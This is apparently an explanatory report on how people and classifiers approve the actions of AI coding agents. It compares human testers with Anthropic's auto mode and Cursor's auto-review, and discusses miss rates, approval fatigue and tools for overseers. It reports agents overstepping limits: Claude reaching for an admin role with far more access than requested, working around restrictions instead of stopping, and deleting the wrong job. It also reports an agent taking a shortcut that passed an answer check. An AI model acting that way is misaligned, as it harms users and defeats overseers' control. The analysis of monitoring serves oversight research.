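If either the testers or auto mode could have vetoed a command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so they would have been a poor backup when it made mistakes.

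The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it may not explain the whole decline. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

A catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who blocks everything catches 100%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode in this experiment, but other figures suggest that both rates are low. In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of requests for single actions, so they wrongly reject at most 3%. In tests Anthropic described in March, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' work.

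The announcement calls the participants professional testers, but Willison's (2026) blog post, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes a chart caption that calls them "paid developers". Either way, they weren't protecting their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, and the dangerous commands were obvious, so they should have found them easier to catch than usual. The experiment is good evidence that people who approve commands one by one miss most of the dangerous ones, though the exact figure of 13.6% may not hold elsewhere.

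In the refund example, suppose the manager approves every right list and catches 13.6% of the wrong ones. The fraction she misses, m, is then 0.864, so asking her gains 6(1 − m) = 6 × 0.136, or about 0.8, before costs, compared with 6 for a faultless manager. If she caught wrong lists at the testers' early rate of 17%, asking would gain about 1.0, and at their late rate of 5% it would gain 0.3. With an asking cost of 0.5, asking would be worthwhile at the early rate but not at the late one. These figures are only illustrative, because a manager who found that three lists in ten were wrong would probably read them more closely than testers who met one bad command in a whole session.

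### How auto mode divides the decisions

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, sends each action to the agent, a classifier or the user.

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, and whatever the user's own narrow rules allow | The agent |
| Editing files inside the project | The agent, and the user can review and undo the edits later |
| Running commands, fetching web pages, using outside services, changing files elsewhere | The classifier |
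| Continuing after three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session | The user |

The classifier is a language model that compares each action with what the user has authorised. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. For example, if a user writes "clean up old branches", the classifier should not treat this as permission to delete branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server.

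The system checks actions in two stages. In the March tests, a quick check that leans towards blocking stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check, which reviews only what the quick one has flagged, cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured that share on only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond an employee's instructions, so the true rate after both checks could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

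When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed, or asks the user for the go-ahead. In one case inside the company, somebody asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it because the role gave far more access than the person had requested.

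On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, though Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps on those plans. It justified the switch by the approval rates, the experiment with the testers, and the harm done in real use. Among sessions that a safety system had already flagged, a model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and experience. Convenience was another reason for the switch, since business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

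Cursor, the coding tool involved in the PocketOS deletion, now has a similar default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that most actions never reach Cursor's classifier, which decides whether the agent may run them, because they are on an approved list or run in a sandbox (an isolated environment). The classifier can open files in the project, so it can read a script before deciding whether to allow it. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

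Cursor's 4% includes correct blocks, so it isn't comparable with the 0.4% for Claude Code. Gomes and McPeak's figures suggest that users face fewer interruptions than before, but not that users are safer, because the figures don't include a rate of missed dangers.

### The case against handing approval to a classifier

Willison, a software developer, accepts that a classifier is better than making people approve actions all day, but points out that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison wants independent confirmation of the company's results and would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a wrong approval does less damage.

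The change may leave careful reviewers worse off. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who examined each action, and that it shouldn't replace careful human review of critical systems. The August announcement still advises users to check high-stakes changes themselves. But the default also applies to people who would have read the prompts, unless they change it.

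An agent that seldom stops also does more, so it may attempt more dangerous actions. In the experiment, 86.4% of the dangerous commands got past the testers and 11.0% got past auto mode, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before more got through in total. At the 17% miss rate from March, it would have to attempt about five times as many. Auto mode therefore has a comfortable margin over inattentive users, but it has none over a user who catches nine in ten dangerous commands.

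The classifier is worse at catching less obvious dangers. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission were not, and found a miss rate significantly higher than the 17% in Anthropic's own tests. One important reason was that the agent could do damage by editing files, which auto mode allows without a classifier check. Anthropic had found a related problem with the commands that the classifier does check. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which didn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

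Even a more accurate classifier would not have the user's authority. It can estimate whether she would agree, but she may have a reason to refuse that she has never written down, or she may want to make the decision herself, like the woman whose agent deleted her promotional emails.

However, a person who approves a request without reading it hasn't really made the decision either. The better argument for a classifier is that it could handle the routine requests and leave people with the few that need their knowledge or consent. This would work only if people read those few more carefully, and neither Anthropic's announcement nor Cursor's account reports whether they do.

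### Approving less and interrupting more

Some users had already changed how they supervise agents before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, people did so more than 40% of the time. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times.

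Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder says, less favourably, that they grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even experienced users let more than nine turns in ten run without interruption. The figures fit both descriptions, because users may have watched and approved those turns or not watched them at all. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more corrections however closely they watched.

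A person can't interrupt a fast, irreversible action like the PocketOS deletion in time, but such actions may be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times in a thousand actions, provided it could recognise them. The estimate comes from a model that classified each action separately, and the sample probably included some tests and simulations.

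The agent's own questions are another form of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. The study also sorted 500,000 of the agent's stops and 500,000 user interruptions by reason. The most common reasons are below.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
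|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
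| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine of the agent's stops was to ask for permission. People's most common reason for interrupting suggests that the agent sometimes lacked a fact it could have asked for. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, but counting its questions doesn't show whether it does. To find out, researchers need tasks in which they already know what information is missing, like those Trinh and colleagues built.

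An agent may also fail to stop when it meets a barrier. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions, in most of which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

Approving and interrupting both require the person to recognise when something is wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies often give people this job without the means to do it. They say an overseer needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. They found that builders concentrate on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a usable account of the agent's work.

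Their evidence comes mainly from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then for the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and anyone who checked only the answer would have approved it. The researchers found the shortcut by reconstructing what the agent had done.

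Such reconstruction can take longer than the task is worth. In another of Passi and Singh's examples, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, when asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Following the work live is even harder, because the agents may change the plan while the person is reading it.

Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing the overseer a few informative signs rather than everything. A researcher in the laboratory used a graph of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines didn't alternate, the analysis had gone wrong somewhere. For the refund manager, a comparable sign might be the number of payments to recently opened accounts. But no single sign catches every error. The researcher also described one that shifted every label by one video frame and left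 the graphs looking plausible. Whoever chooses the signs also decides what the overseer won't see, which is the difficulty Emmons and colleagues found with helpful omissions.

An overseer who cannot prevent a failure may still get the blame for it. Passi and Singh call this person a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A manager who has to approve four hundred refund lists a day is in this position, because every mistaken payment carries her approval. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent, and that builders let people trace any part of a result back to the steps that produced it.

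The laboratory cases show that an agent can reach an acceptable answer by an unacceptable method, but not how often this happens in other work. The recommendations would also take more human time per decision. Passi and Singh accept that an agent loses much of its value if people must review everything it does, so an organisation that follows their advice has to choose which decisions are worth that time.

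### Better requests for approval

An agent can ask less often by asking about its plan rather than each action. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with plans, although it doesn't measure how many dangerous ones they catch. Plans are also closer to the decisions people already make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions on average. A user who approves a plan for those ten actions answers one question, about the part of the work she understands best. Similarly, the refund manager could approve the rule for choosing customers and a limit on the total, and leave the separate batches to the agent.

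An agent can still carry out a good plan badly. The plan for the fruit-fly task was sound, but the agent skipped a step. Anthropic describes a case in which a user told an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A plan that said "cancel the job" would have looked reasonable. So if people approve only plans, something else, which could be a classifier, has to check each action against the plan.

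The action can also change after the person has approved it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the rules in force, and a digital fingerprint of the item she approved, then checking that record just before any irreversible action. Only a separate program has the password or key needed to carry out the action, and it does so only if everything matches. If the refund agent added a customer to the list after the manager had approved it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the payment wouldn't go through. An earlier approval can cover a new case only if the relevant circumstances are the same.

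Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea on 271,035 records of past code reviews, translations and writing suggestions, not against an approval system in real use. On artificial workflows, their checker rejected plans whose approval step was missing or of the wrong kind. The scheme fails if the agent can get the key, and many programming agents can currently access their users' passwords. The record would also help after an accident by showing whether the manager had the relevant facts in front of her when she approved the payment.

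But no one can tell from the record whether she read them. A company could test its own reviewers as the experiment did, by occasionally inserting fake dangerous requests and counting how many they catch. The agent could also use their catch rate to estimate m, which it needs to judge whether asking them is worth the trouble.
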